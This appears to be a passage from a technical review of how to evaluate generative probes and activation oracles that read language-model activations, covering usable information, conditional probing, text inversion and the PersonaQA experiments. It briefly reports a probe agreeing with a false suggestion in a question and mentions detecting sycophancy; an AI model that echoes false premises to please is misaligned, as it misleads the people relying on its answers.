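Comparing the probe with the uniform code overstates the evidence that it can read the target from the activation. With the activation, the probe saves 3.1 bits per person over the uniform code, but 3 of those bits come from what it can predict from the name. The activation saves only the other 0.1 bits, which over 1,000 people is 100 bits out of 3,100.

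The baseline can also be the same probe with an activation from a different person, but that activation may strongly indicate the wrong country. If it raised the baseline code length to 2 bits, the saving would appear to be 1.1 bits, mostly because the baseline had got worse. An empty input can also inflate the saving if the probe was not trained on empty inputs. The cautious choice is to measure the saving against the shortest code available without the true activation, including the code of a probe trained to answer from the question alone.

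Even a genuine saving may come from text. In the example, the probe might have read "Nantes" from the activation and inferred the country. The secret-word test of Torrielli and colleagues rules out this explanation, because they gave the targets the same 100 prompts for every secret word, and neither the prompts nor the questions to the oracle contained the word. Without activations, the best possible code is uniform and takes $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits.

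Torrielli and colleagues did not report a code length. Their log-loss scores measure how well an oracle's confidence predicts whether it is right, which is a different quantity. But their accuracies are enough to construct a code. When the oracle for Qwen3-8B chose from the list, it was right 64.6% of the time. Sender and receiver can give its choice a probability of 0.646 and divide the rest equally among the other 19 words. The average cost is then

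$$-0.646\log_2 0.646 - 0.354\log_2\frac{0.354}{19} \approx 2.4\ \text{bits},$$

a saving of about 1.9 bits per word. For the least accurate of the four oracles, at 53.3%, the same calculation gives a saving of 1.3 bits. A code that used the oracle's full set of probabilities might save more. These savings do come from the activations, but they apply to someone who already has a list of 20 words that includes the right one.

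## Usable information and what an activation adds to the text

In the secret-word test, every target model received the same prompts, so only the activations could distinguish one word from another. In most tests of generative probes, however, the answer depends at least partly on the text the target read. The experimenter already has that text and wants to know what the activation adds to it. Pimentel and colleagues proved that the activation adds nothing under the standard definition of information.

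### The data-processing argument

According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on a variable can increase the information it carries about something else. BERT computes its activations from a sentence $S$, so they carry at most as much information about a grammatical label $T$ as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. A function must then exist that turns the activations back into the sentence, and the inequality applies to that step too:

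$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

The first and last quantities are the same, so the middle one must equal them.

Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences produce the same vector. They argue that a collision is infinitely unlikely because sentences are countable and vectors are not. For models that read from left to right, Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved that different inputs produce different vectors, apart from contrived cases such as two vocabulary entries with identical embeddings. Their theorem also covers networks with random weights, so mutual information cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

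The preference for strong probes comes from the same framework. If $H_q(T\mid R)$ is a probe's average loss when it predicts the label from the activation $R$, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest one.

Control functions, which replace the activation with a vector that depends only on the word, do not avoid the problem. With perfect probes, the gain over such a control is the information the rest of the sentence adds about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this gain is a fact about language and would be the same for any model that preserves the sentence.

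Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that the framework leaves out how easily a probe can extract information. One of their control functions used fastText vectors, which were pretrained on large amounts of text, and the other used vectors learned from scratch along with the probe. Both in effect identify the word, so in theory they carry the same information about its tag. Yet for Tamil, with only 6,329 training words, the probe's remaining uncertainty was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with the vectors learned from scratch. With BERT's activations it was 0.58 bits, slightly worse than with fastText and far better than with the other control. FastText probably beat the vectors learned from scratch because it places similar words close together, which lets a probe predict the tags of words that weren't in its training data. Pimentel and colleagues call this property ease of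 extraction and leave its definition to future work, though they cite one paper in a footnote that may already define it.

### Information for a limited reader

That paper is by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their measure starts from a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of models that someone is able to use for prediction. The usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$, also called V-information, is

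$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a null input that contains no information about $Y$, and "inf" is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach. The formula therefore subtracts the best loss with the input from the best loss without it. If the family contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

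Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to illustrate the effect of a smaller family. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages, so a message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. A family of ordinary language-processing models would learn almost nothing about those plans from the encrypted version and a good deal from the plain one, so decryption raises the usable information even though it adds no facts.

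A language model's layers can have a similar effect when they turn a sentence into a form that a linear classifier can use. The reverse step in Pimentel and colleagues' proof requires a function that recovers the sentence from the activations, and a given probe may be unable to compute that function. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for GPT-2, where the activations determine a single correct text but finding it efficiently is difficult.

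Xu and colleagues say their measure, usable information, violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality still holds for mutual information and usable information is a different quantity.

The family must also meet a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, which becomes important for language models. For every prediction that a member of the family can make, the family must contain a member that makes that prediction whatever the input. Linear classifiers meet the condition because a classifier whose weights are all zero ignores its input. The condition ensures that usable information is never negative, since a model can always disregard an unhelpful input.

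### Conditioning on a baseline

The original formula has a single input, but researchers often want to know what an activation adds to another input. They used to train one probe on the activation and another on a baseline, such as word vectors, and subtract the baseline's score from the activation's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this can fail. Suppose a representation encodes part of speech only for words whose part of speech depends on context. It would score below the word vectors, because most words are unambiguous, even though it contains the information the word vectors lack.

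Their solution is to give the baseline $B$ to both probes:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R).$$

$H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average loss that the probe family $\mathcal V$ can reach given the inputs after the conditioning bar. One probe receives the baseline joined to the activation, and the other receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. Because both probes receive the baseline, the activation doesn't need to contain the information the baseline already provides.

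Hewitt and colleagues used this method to re-examine ELMo's two upper layers, which Hewitt and Liang had compared using control tasks. Subtracting separate scores gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the difference between the layers. The second layer had seemed worse partly because word identity was harder to extract from it.

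Hewitt and colleagues also used conditional probing to answer the data-processing argument. A code that assigns every sentence a unique integer has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's activations, but nobody would find it as useful. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing may not be well founded, whereas Hewitt and colleagues argued that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information.

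### Scoring one answer at a time

An average can hide which answers benefited from the input. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a score for a single example:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y)+\log_2 g'[x](y).$$

To compute pointwise V-information (PVI), one model, $g'$, is fine-tuned on inputs and labels, and another, $g$, on labels with an empty input. An example's PVI is the number of bits by which the loss on the correct label is lower under $g'$ than under $g$. The average PVI over the data gives the usable information.

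The score for a single example can be negative. In a dataset of grammaticality judgements, the sentence "Wash you!" scored −4.6 bits, so the model given the sentence assigned the correct label, "ungrammatical", about a twenty-fourth of the probability that the label had without the sentence. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples had wrong labels.

The label can also be a text. *REV* (2022) adapts the conditional measure to score written explanations by the new information they provide in support of an answer, so an explanation that only restates the answer scores low. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) applies the measure to a task where the model must predict a whole rewritten sentence.

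For a generative probe, the score can reveal an influence that accuracy misses. Suppose a target treats Alice Milliat as Belgian, and the probe gives "Belgium" a probability of 0.1% without the activation and 25% with it. This is a gain of about 8 bits, even though the probe may still answer "France". With an ordinary target, the activation might raise the probability of "France" from 90% to 91%, a gain of about 0.02 bits. The probe's correct answer would then come almost entirely from its own knowledge.

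### Choosing a family for a generative probe

*Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) takes this approach to decoders that answer questions about embeddings, vectors that each represent a text. In its account, the result measures what an embedding makes accessible to a stated kind of predictor. Applying the approach to activations requires choosing a family of predictors, a null input and a baseline.

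The simplest family is one fixed language model with a prompt. In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this to text classification by giving one model two prompts instead of fine-tuning two models. One prompt contained worked examples with inputs and labels, and the other contained only the labels. Scores from different worked examples had an average correlation of 0.55, but 23% of the correlations were below 0.3.

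A fixed model also lacks optional ignorance, because nothing ensures that it will ignore a misleading input. On the grammaticality dataset, GPT-3 answered 72% of items correctly. Its scores averaged 1.2 bits on those items and −7.7 bits on the rest, or about −1.3 bits per sentence overall. Usable information cannot be negative, so this average is not an estimate of it. An untrained probe such as Patchscopes could also produce a negative average, since an unfamiliar vector may disrupt its predictions.

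The other natural family consists of all adapters of a given size on a given pretrained model. The experimenter trains one adapter with activations and another without them. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that most neural networks satisfy the condition on families if fine-tuning leaves no parameters frozen, but LoRA freezes nearly all of them, so a small adapter may be unable to cancel the effect of an injected vector. The remedy is to add to the family a version of each probe that receives a constant vector in place of the activation, so that the best loss with the activation is never worse than the best loss without it.

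The natural null input is the question $q$ alone, with constant vectors at the placeholders. With this null input, the strongest probe does not always give the highest estimate of usable information, unlike in Pimentel and colleagues' framework. If the null input were empty, any reasonable probe family could learn how common each label is, so the loss without the activation would be about the same for all of them, and a larger family would extract at least as much information. But when the question contains a person's name, a larger model can often answer it without the activation. Suppose a small probe has a loss of 4 bits per answer without the activation and 2 bits with it, while a large probe has losses of 1 bit and 0.5 bits. The large probe predicts better in both conditions, but its usable information is only 0.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the small probe.

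If $x$ is the text the target read and $h$ the activation, the quantity of interest is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to y\mid q,x)=H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid q,x)-H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid q,x,h).$$

Both probes should have the same training, except that only one receives the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues built a suitable text-only counterpart by training Llama 3.1 on LatentQA's questions with the source text in place of the activations.

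Usable information describes the best probe in a family but leaves out how hard that probe is to find, which an online code includes. Hewitt and colleagues regard the two measures as complementary. With enough answers, the reduction in description length per answer should approach the usable information, because the extra bits from early training are spread over more answers.

### When a copy of the target reads the text

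The conditional quantity runs into difficulty when the probe is a copy of the target. Let $M_\ell(x)$ stand for the target's computation up to layer $\ell$. The activation is the result of that computation, so for any probe $f$,

$$f(q,x,h)=f\big(q,x,M_\ell(x)\big).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the question and the text. A copy that receives the text can compute $M_\ell(x)$ as it reads. If it can also carry out whatever $f$ does with the result, the best loss is the same with or without the activation, and the conditional usable information is zero.

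Suppose a target model reads a maths problem and judges whether it is solvable, and an experimenter asks the probe for that judgement. Given only the experimenter's question, the probe has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Adding either the activation or the text of the problem reduces this to 0.2 bits, and adding both also leaves it at 0.2. The probe could produce these results by reading the judgement from the activation, or by recovering the problem from the activation and working out the judgement again. Both methods would tie with the text-only baseline, so the test cannot distinguish them.

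Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues expected a probe that uses privileged information to do better than an otherwise identical model given only the text. The rerun argument undermines that expectation, because the text-only model has the same weights and can reach the same verdict. Their narrower conclusion, that the task does not require privileged information, still holds. Prompting cannot reveal privileged information, and asking a copy of the model about the text is a form of prompting. Conditional usable information can therefore measure what the activation offers beyond prompting, but not whether a probe read the activation.

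The result also depends on who the outside observer is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that access may be privileged relative to an observer limited to one context, but not relative to one who can sample the model's choices repeatedly.

A copy of the target reproduces its activations exactly only if the text comes before the question, in the same format the target received, because a left-to-right model's activations depend on everything earlier in the prompt. An adapter also changes the activations that the copy computes. The copy also has fewer layers left in which to use the activation. In a model with 36 layers, it reaches the layer-18 activation with 18 layers left, whereas an oracle that receives this activation after its second layer has 34 left. If the oracle does better with the activation than the copy does with the text, the extra layers may be the reason.

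A model may also be able to rerun a computation without being able to report the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. In each case, the model trained to predict itself did no better than the other model trained on the same claims. Li, Guo and colleagues found the opposite when they asked models whether deleting part of a text, such as a hint, would change a target model's answer. A copy of the target predicted this better than other models did, even without receiving any activations.

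A tie with the text-only baseline is therefore possible but not guaranteed. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the oracle that explained its target's revisions beat that baseline. But the oracle had been fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, while the baseline had no matching training on text, so some of the advantage may have come from practice at answering.

### A weaker reader of the text

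One way to avoid the tie is to compare the probe with a reader that cannot rerun the target. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) places a probe's score between a floor, the score achievable from a restricted description of the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. By the same data-processing argument, no probe of a deterministic model can in principle exceed the ceiling. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom and reports how much of it a probe recovers.

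For four published studies of language models, the floor came from simple features of the input, mostly counts of short sequences of letters or words. Some probes scored well above it. For example, probes trained on the truth of statements about numbers reached 97% accuracy on Spanish–English translations, where the floor was 49%. Probes that identified a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 94% to 98%, but the floor was 92% to 98%. Language models had generated these conversations through role-play designed to reveal the attributes, so the scores cannot show whether the probed model, Llama-2-Chat, represented them.

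Garg's other experiments show why a probe's score should be compared with the highest achievable score as well as with the baseline. When the data changed so that the input contained less information about the answer, the activation's contribution beyond the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The largest possible contribution also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The probe still recovered about 95% of the possible contribution, so the decline came from the data and not from a worse representation.

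Simple text features are a useful baseline for a linear probe, but a generative probe can beat them without reading anything the target has concluded. In one of the four studies, probes predicted the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations, and letter sequences in the place names alone explained 61% of the variance for places around the world. A generative probe could recover the name "Nantes" from the activations and supply the coordinates from its own knowledge, so it would score far above that baseline whether or not the target had retrieved the coordinates.

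### Questions that the text cannot answer

The rerun argument depends on the copy having the same weights as the target. An experimenter can break that condition by fine-tuning only the target on new facts, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues did with facts about invented people. The text-only reader must then be the unmodified model, because the fine-tuned target could recall those facts when given the text.

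With several modified targets, the activation can add information even for a reader with unlimited computing power. If ten copies of a model are each fine-tuned on a different nationality for the same person, the activation depends on the target's weights as well as the text, so the data-processing inequality no longer forces its contribution to zero. The best text-only code takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, per answer, and any saving must come from the activation. If the probe's loss stays at 3.3 bits, it has extracted nothing about nationality, although another kind of probe might.

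Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest creating such differences without fine-tuning, by using models with different training cut-off dates so that the target's training data covers events missing from the probe's. They also propose collecting inputs on which the two models disagree. If the probe changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it may be reading the target's knowledge. The new answer should match the target's, since an unfamiliar vector could also change the probe's answer at random.

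The rerun argument is harder to avoid for questions about what the target will write next. For *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This makes guessing harder for an ordinary reader, but a copy of the target can continue the first part and answer from what it writes.

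## Whether the probe reports the target's knowledge or its own

Testing whether a probe's answers come from its target requires facts that the target has learned and the probe has not. The usual tests of generative probes instead used facts that both models had learned in pretraining, such as the currency of New Zealand. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues measured how well a model could answer these test questions without any activations, then invented people and trained only the target on their biographies.

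### Privileged information

In the philosophy of mind, a person has privileged access to a mental state, such as a headache, if others cannot observe it directly. Li and colleagues borrow the term for what an experimenter can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, describe an activation as having two parts:

$$h \approx z_{\mathrm{public}} \oplus z_{\mathrm{private}}.$$

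The public part holds features of the input that any competent model could extract, such as the subject of a question. The private part holds information about this model's own processing, such as whether it retrieved the answer from memory.

Read strictly, the definition excludes most of what researchers have tested. A model fine-tuned on a biography will usually state the facts when asked, so prompting reveals them. Researchers use such facts because the correct answers are known. If prompting could not elicit a belief, they would have no easy way to check the probe's report of it. The experiments therefore test a weaker condition, that a probe can report something the target knows when neither the target's input nor the probe's own weights contain it. If a probe fails this test, there is little reason to trust its reports about beliefs that nobody can check.

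### Six fact tasks without activations

Li and colleagues began with six tasks from earlier work on generative probes. In one, the target received a short text, such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the probe had to name the country's currency. In the other tasks, it had to name the country a dish comes from, an athlete's position or sport, the company behind a product, or the constellation of a star. One probe was fine-tuned on LatentQA and received the activations at every token. The other, Patchscopes, received a single activation. The target and both probes were copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, another copy received the text and the question but no activations.

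The text-only model averaged 0.64, the same as the LatentQA probe, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. Patchscopes was also unstable, and its average rose to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation one input at a time instead of in parallel.

The LatentQA probe beat the text-only model on both questions about athletes, by 7 or 8 percentage points. On those questions, it may have used information that was not in the text. But its training also taught it to answer briefly, which helped it under the test's 20-token limit. With Ministral 8B in every role, the text-only model had the higher average, 0.68 against 0.61.

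A tie means that these tasks can't establish whether the probe read the target's activations. It may have read them, because a copy of the target can recompute the same activations from the text and do equally well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* mentions a similar comparison, in which a text-only model trained on the same objective as the oracle performed about as well, but considers the result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

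### Recovering the text and answering from it

The text-only model was given the exact input, while a probe is given only activations. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the activations preserve enough of the input for a probe to succeed by reconstructing the text and answering from it. They trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct texts from their layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. They then used this copy to reconstruct the inputs of the six fact tasks, which were not in its training data, and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama with the questions.

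With activations from every token, the reconstructions were nearly verbatim. They scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in word sequences. The answers from reconstructed text were as good on average as those from the original text or from the LatentQA probe:

| Question | LatentQA probe | Patchscopes | Original text, no activations | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
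| Country of a dish | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A single activation preserved much less. The best reconstructions, from a smaller model, T5-Base, had a BLEU score of only 13. They often kept a sentence's structure but changed its details, so that "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so, answers based on these reconstructions were right more often than Patchscopes' answers on five of the six tasks when both methods had one activation from layer 15 and one attempt at an answer.

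The inversion experiment shows that a probe could solve these tasks by recovering text, but not that the LatentQA probe works this way internally. Li and colleagues also acknowledge a small gap in the argument. A reconstruction might contain something the target added to its input, which the answering model could then use. They consider this unlikely because the training rewarded exact copying.

Sometimes the answer came from the wording of the question rather than from the activation or the probe's own knowledge. Li and colleagues added false suggestions to the question about the New Zealand coin. When they wrote that the currency might be the forint, the LatentQA probe answered that it was the New Zealand dollar. When they wrote that it must be the shekel, the probe answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

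### PersonaQA

To get facts that only the target had been trained on, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 invented people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. The dataset has three versions, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate target on the texts for each. In the original version, the attributes fit the stereotypes of the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing. In the fantasy version, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

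In the test, the target's only input was "My name is Mohammad Aziz", a sentence absent from its training texts. The probe received the target's activations and had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for".

The LatentQA probe named the right country for 72% of people in the original version and 3% in the shuffled one. Li and colleagues then marked the probe's answers about the shuffled target against the stereotyped attributes, which that target had never been taught:

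| Attribute | Original target | Shuffled target, marked against what it learned | Shuffled target, marked against stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The probe almost always answered with the country stereotypically associated with the name, such as "Pakistan", although the target had learned a different one, such as "France". It gave the stereotyped country more often with this target than with the one that had learned the stereotyped countries. One would expect this if the probe recovered the name from the activations and relied on its own associations with it. Ministral showed the same pattern more strongly, with 100% of countries right in the original version and 1% in the shuffled one.

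Patchscopes appeared to do better on the shuffled set, with 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but luck explains most of this result. It had one attempt per layer of the probe, and a single correct output was enough. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama the same number of attempts without any activations, and it scored 19% in both categories, even though its wordier answers put it at a disadvantage under the 20-token limit.

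On the fantasy set, both probes scored zero for every attribute. When prompted directly, the target gave the right country for 86% of people and the right board game for 50%, so it had learned the facts. Li and colleagues conclude that probes may be limited to their own world knowledge. But the zeros are limited evidence for this, because the word "zephyrball" was not in the probe's training data and the probe would have had to spell it from a vector. A probe might detect that a person plays an unfamiliar sport and still score zero. The shuffled set is a fairer test because all its answers are ordinary words.

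### Teaching the probe the invented facts

Li and colleagues next removed the vocabulary problem. They made a larger fantasy set of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained the target on all 200 people and, before LatentQA training, trained the probe on 160 of them. This exposed the probe to the invented words but not to any facts about the remaining 40 people, who formed the test set.

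The LatentQA probe now scored between 15% and 33% depending on the attribute, instead of zero. To check whether these answers came from the target, Li and colleagues gave the taught probe activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned any of the invented facts. Averaged over the six attributes, the results were:

| Probe | Target that learned the facts | Target that never learned them |
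|---|---|---|
| LatentQA probe | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Linear probe | 0.25 | Not tested |

The probes did slightly better with the ordinary Llama than with the target that had the answers, even though nothing in the ordinary Llama's activations could reveal that someone likes zephyrball. On favourite food, the LatentQA probe scored 45% with the ordinary Llama and 25% with the other target.

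Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe reports its own knowledge, but guessing may be enough to explain the result. If ten values are equally common, a guess is right 10% of the time, and guesses about 40 people will reach 20% accuracy or more about once in 24 tries. If some values are more common, or an attribute has fewer than ten values, a probe that has learned the frequencies can do considerably better than 10%. LatentQA training also doesn't teach a probe to answer that the information is missing, so it will guess even when there is nothing to read.

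The calculation for Patchscopes is different because it had 32 chances. If each output named one of ten values at random, at least one would be right with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97.$$

A score of 35% is therefore far below what 32 independent guesses would give. To reach it, the outputs for each person need to contain only three or four different values.

There is also some evidence against recall. Li and colleagues describe the names in the second test as ones that the probe knew and the target did not. Before its LatentQA training, the probe could give the right value for 66% to 97% of the people it had learned about, for every attribute except country. If it had recovered those names and recalled the facts, it should have scored much higher than 27%. Either it rarely recovered the names, or the LatentQA training made the facts harder to recall.

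Whichever explanation is right, the ordinary Llama's score is a baseline for answering without reading the target. The probes did no better than this baseline on the target that knew the facts, so their scores on that target are not evidence that they read it.

### The results from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with activation oracles, whose training is much broader than LatentQA alone. They recreated the shuffled version with 100 people, none of whom kept an original attribute. The targets were copies of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, each fine-tuned on 50,000 biographies and interviews. The oracles had trained only on activations from the unmodified models. Each oracle received the activations from "My name is" followed by the person's name, then an open question such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

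For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training set. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the oracles extract some information that exists only in the target's weights.

This is better evidence of reading than anything in the original experiments. The oracle had one attempt per question, the answers were ordinary words, and relying on the stereotype of the name would have given the wrong answer. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so randomly guessing one of those values would be right about 3% to 5% of the time.

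The comparison with an untrained model is less convincing because such a model often fails to give a usable answer. An oracle that has learned to reply with a short, popular choice, such as football or pizza, could beat it without reading anything from the target. Applying the same oracle to a target that never learned about these people would show how much these guesses help, as the ordinary Llama did in the earlier experiment. Popular answers are less likely to explain the 35% result than the 14% one.

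It is also unclear why Claude did so much better. Adding more kinds of training data helped the open-weight oracles but made no measurable difference to the Claude oracle. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the Claude target may have stored the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained the oracle, such as using full fine-tuning instead of an adapter, may have mattered.

### How high a score is possible

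An accuracy of 14% would be poor if the activations contained all the facts, but good if they contained only a fifth of them. Karvonen and colleagues could not use a linear probe to find out which was the case, because three to five examples of each value are too few to train one. They point out that linear probes reached only about 25% on Li and colleagues' larger fantasy set.

That figure is a weak guide to the ceiling. Each of Li and colleagues' linear probes had to learn up to ten categories from the 4,096-number activations of 160 people, about 16 examples per category, and fitting stopped after five iterations. On sports, the target answered correctly for 97% of the people when prompted, and the linear probe for 25%. The activation may have lacked the fact, or the linear probe may have had too little training to find it. Country was an exception, because the target itself got only 20%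 of the answers right, so the LatentQA probe's 20% and the linear probe's 18% could hardly have been higher.

The targets in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment had learned the facts unevenly, too. They answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations do not represent the facts robustly. But accuracy on yes-or-no questions can understate what a model knows if it tends to answer "no". *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports an oracle whose accuracy at detecting sycophancy was exactly 0.50, although the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.83. The same could be true of the targets. The oracles for Llama and Qwen were more accurate on yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned targets themselves, so the activations may contain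 more information than the targets' answers show.

The target's prompt also limits what the probe can find. "My name is Mohammad Aziz" does not require the target to recall his favourite food, and the target may do so only when a question makes it relevant. The fact would then be in the target's weights but not in the recorded activation, so even a probe that read the activation perfectly would miss it.

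Li and colleagues ran one test in which the target's prompt called for the answer: it listed a person's attributes and ended with "Their name is". Li and colleagues inserted the target's activations into the same layer of a probe trained on the original dataset rather than the shuffled one. The probe never produced a correct full name. It produced part of the name in up to 14% of cases, but only with activations from the last few layers. By those layers, the target was about to output the first name as its next token, and the probe's remaining layers only completed the prediction. Li and colleagues recommend the logit lens for reading such predictions. A fact is easier to read when the target is about to state it, but there is then less need for a generative probe.

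### Questions on which models disagree

Fine-tuning a target on invented people is artificial, and the target may store those facts differently from ones learned in pretraining. Ashuach and colleagues instead used natural differences between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They had the models answer factual and mathematical questions, then trained linear probes to predict from the activation at the end of a question whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, while others used those of a different model that had read the same question.

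On the full test sets, the other models' activations mostly worked just as well, because the models tended to get the same questions right. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one will succeed usually predicts success for the other.

Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as it would if the model were retrieving facts from memory. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

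Selecting these questions may exaggerate the effect. If the other model's activations show that it will succeed, they point to the wrong prediction on every question in the subset. The other model's probe may therefore have done worse partly because its input was misleading, and not only because a useful signal was missing. But a model's activations can mislead in this way only if they contain information specific to that model, so the evidence that such information exists still holds.

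A generative probe could be tested in the same way if it came from a different model family and had different knowledge from its target. Li and colleagues tried this with little success. They trained Ministral on LatentQA to read Llama's activations, and it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six fact tasks, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a copy of Llama. Given activations from a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it named Japan as the dish's country of origin. They did not rule out that better training would help. A Qwen3-4B probe later read Llama through the adapter from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* and scored 0.439 on questions about what short texts said, close to a Llama probe's 0.492. This result does not show whether the method can also transfer what the target knows beyond the text.

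### Turning the activation into text before answering

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. In its method, AVPO, an inverter reconstructs the text from a single activation without seeing the question, and a second, frozen language model answers from the reconstruction alone. If the answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the mistake was already in the reconstruction.

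Once the inverter has learned to reconstruct texts, it writes eight candidates for each training activation, and a reward ranks them:

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A.$$

$G$ and $D$ measure how well the second model can use the candidate to answer questions about the gist and the details of the source, and $A$ measures how closely the names and numbers in the candidate match those in the source. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the inverter to make a high-scoring candidate more likely relative to a low-scoring one. This comparison was essential, because training on high-scoring candidates alone barely improved the answers.

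With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, a Qwen3-4B inverter scored 0.624 after repeated rounds of this training, while the best probe that answered questions directly scored 0.492. The comparison somewhat favours AVPO because the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the training rewards and graded the test. Another drawback is that 37% of the final reconstructions consisted largely of repeated phrases.

One test used one-sentence summaries of patient notes, which were unlike anything in training, and scored names, ages and sexes by fixed rules instead of with a language model. Three probes that answered questions directly, including an activation oracle, invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for AVPO. AVPO gave the right name for 3% of patients and the others for 1% to 9%, so it was no better at finding the name. Because AVPO mostly left the name out, the answering model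 had no name to report, which is much less harmful for a researcher than a false one.

AVPO can also leave out information that the activation contains. The direct probes identified the patient's sex almost perfectly, so the activation must have contained it. With AVPO's reconstructions, accuracy was 70%, no better than the answering model did without any text. The inverter had scored 96% before DPO, so DPO evidently led it to drop this detail in favour of others.

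The method only partly separates the information in the activation from the models' own knowledge. A reader can see whether "France" appeared in the reconstruction or only in the final answer. But the inverter is also a language model and can fill a gap with a plausible detail, as T5-Base did with the Emirates Stadium. In an experiment, researchers can catch such errors by comparing the reconstruction with the source text. This comparison shows which parts of the input they can still recover at a given layer, and it requires no access to the target's beliefs.

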